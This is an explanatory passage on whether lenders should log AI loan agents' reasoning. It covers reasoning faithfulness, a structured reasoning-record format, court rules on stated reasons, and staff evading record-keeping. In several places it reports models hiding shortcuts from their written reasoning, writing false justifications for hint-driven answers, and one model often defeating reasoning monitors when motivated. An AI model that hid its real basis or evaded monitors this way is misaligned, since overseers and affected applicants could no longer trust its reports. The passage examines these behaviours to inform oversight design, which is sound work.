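In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because the hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. Exame reports that, for some models, other measures rated more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test as faithful. Under either definition, an investigator who doesn't already know about the manager's note could not discover it from reasoning that never refers to it.

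Training could make omissions more common. If a developer penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning them but take them just as often. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would then think its behaviour had improved.

In a safety report on a new model, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against the software that monitors its models' reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful. A lender that plans to rely on logged reasoning should ask its provider whether it does the same. Thezvi concludes from the report that even without such training, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. That loss of performance would offer a lender little protection on an easy task such as reading a payslip.

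### Whether to log it anyway

The reasons that Bindschaedler and colleagues gave for leaving reasoning out of the Flight Recorder are not equally strong.

The weakest objection to recording a model's reasoning is that reasoning varies between models. That variation makes reasoning hard to fit into a standard set of fields, but a lender can store it as plain text and hash it like any other output. An investigation concerns one decision by one version, so it doesn't matter much that another version would have written something else.

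Privacy is a more serious concern, because the text may repeat details from the file or contain guesses about the applicant's health or family. The lender could encrypt the text, store it apart from the main log and delete it sooner. Applicants might still be able to demand a copy, and some lenders would prefer not to hold such guesses at all.

A lender bound by a contractual ban must comply unless it can negotiate different terms. Providers guard the text of their models' reasoning closely. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI models.

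The case for logging reasoning is that it gives an investigator leads that other evidence can confirm. Suppose the loan agent wrote that the payslip was "recent enough". The investigator could rerun the request many times with the payslip dated August and see whether the recommendations changed. The results would be much better evidence of whether the date mattered than the agent's statement.

The absence of a lead means little, because an agent that never mentioned the date may have missed it, or noticed it and written nothing. Reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Exame describes tests in which reading the reasoning helped an AI monitor catch problems, and one in which the monitor missed more violations when it read the reasoning.

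On balance, a lender should log the model's reasoning where its contract and privacy law allow, label the text as model output, and keep it with the evidence. The lender should not copy the text into the field for refusal reasons, where a reader would take it for the lender's own account.

### Reasons as commitments

A lender could instead require someone to state reasons in a fixed form before the lender acts. Such reasons are useful even if they do not describe what happened inside the model. Brandes notes that Jennifer Cobbe distinguishes an explanation of how a decision came about from the reasons why it is justified. A lawyer can test a justification against the evidence without knowing what caused the decision.

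*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording reasoning. Each record contains the claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence, and the *warrant*, which is the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. It also lists the tests the claim failed and the evidence that is missing, and gives a verdict. The system may not make any lasting change until a record with a verdict exists.

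For the invented refusal, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The applicant's current monthly income is 3,200 |
| Evidence | Payslip dated 31 January 2026 |
| Warrant | A payslip shows current income if the applicant's pay has not changed since |
| What would defeat the claim | A pay rise or a new job after January |
| What is missing | Any evidence of income after January |
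| Verdict | Defer until the applicant sends a newer payslip |

Filling in the warrant makes the weak point hard to overlook. In a similar example from Chang and Chang, a rescue team plans a route through a flood. A model confidently predicts that the plan will succeed, but its own scores show that the situation is unlike its training data. The system defers the plan, sends a drone to look, and clears a different route.

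The rescue example is only an illustration, and Chang and Chang report no performance results. They say their scores measure compliance with a stated policy, not the quality of reasoning in general. A language model filling in the fields could write "none" under "missing evidence", and a format check would accept it.

Under US law, judges assess an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Brandes cites three Supreme Court cases on this rule. The court stated it in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), and in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) it said that review should focus on the existing record, not a new one made in court. If the agency's explanation is too thin to review, the reviewing court can ask for more. In a 2020 judgment, the Supreme Court said that the agency may elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one. It said that this keeps agencies accountable and spares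 their opponents from having to contest reasons that keep changing.

If a lender adopted the same rule, Weber could explain in October why the January payslip had seemed current, but the lender could not claim it had really refused the loan because the applicant changed jobs too often. A time stamp on the original reasons would let the lawyer hold the lender to that rule.

EU law likewise separates the statement of reasons from the decision itself. In a 1998 judgment on the duties of EU institutions, the Court of Justice treated missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural fault, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. An institution can therefore give clear reasons for a decision that is unlawful in substance.

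The timing rule works less well for language models than for people. It guards against rationalisations written after the event, but the models that Anthropic rewarded for following hints wrote their false justifications before giving their answers. An agent can produce a fluent, specific reason for every refusal in seconds, and the lender can time-stamp it immediately. The stamp prevents anyone from substituting a different reason later, but the original may still not be the real basis for the refusal.

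### How people respond to record-keeping

Asking for more reasons also changes how employees work. In the survey of 100 practitioners mentioned earlier, from *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the changes positive. One wrote that staff "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

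But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who changed large amounts of information before an audit to meet their performance targets and changed it back afterwards. Brandes summarises the survey as evidence that some practitioners saw colleagues falsify records. In the paper itself, the researchers are more cautious. They include falsification in their own list of possible evasions, but do not say how many respondents had seen it.

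The survey by Chappidi and colleagues cannot show how common any of this is, because they recruited people through an online platform, most respondents had no more than five years' experience, and employees who hide changes to records may well succeed in hiding them from colleagues.

An anchored log would expose changes made to records before an audit. It would do nothing about the subtler evasions on the researchers' list, such as describing events favourably, delaying an entry, or avoiding activities that leave a record, because these happen before the software computes a hash. If the lender added a compulsory field for explaining why a payslip counts as current, officers might paste in the same sentence every time or discuss doubtful cases by phone.

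The lender could search for identical answers across its records, as Brandes did with his own examples. It should also not tie bonuses to what the records show, since the respondent's colleagues altered their records to meet targets.

### Evidence that a decision was sound

To find out whether its refusals are right, the lender needs information that was not in the files when it decided. It can get this from outcomes, expert reviews and appeals, though each source misses different errors.

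*Outcome checks* compare decisions with what happened next. They suit approved loans, because the lender eventually learns who repaid. They are much weaker for refusals, because the lender never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. A lender that looked only at defaults would miss an applicant wrongly refused because of an outdated payslip. To find such errors, it could ask a sample of refused applicants for proof of their income on the date of the decision and count how often the figure it used was wrong.

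*Expert re-review* means that experienced people decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the first result. They need the power to request new documents. From the original file alone, they could criticise the age of the payslip but could not learn that the applicant earned 3,600. The lender could copy the procedure Hu and colleagues used for their 384 pairs, with two independent judgments and a third person to resolve disagreements. Measuring how often the first two agree matters because experts may not share a standard. In Brandes's earlier work on trial registries, reviewers who had to confirm which changes deserved priority did not reach agreement.

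As with planted errors, a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If experts found eight wrong refusals in a random sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so the lender could not tell whether a new rule about payslips had reduced the rate from 8% to 6%.

*Appeals* bring in the applicant, who knows the most about the facts and can correct the income in a day, while an expert might need weeks to obtain the same document. Suppose 40 of the 412 applicants refused in September appealed and the lender reversed 20 decisions. If people with strong cases were the most likely to appeal, the 50% reversal rate would greatly overstate the share of bad refusals. The 20 reversals are about 5% of all refusals, which is closer to a minimum because some applicants with good cases will have given up.

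The number of appeals also depends on what the lender tells people. A lender that sends vague letters may receive fewer appeals than one that gives reasons precise enough to dispute, and so may appear more accurate.
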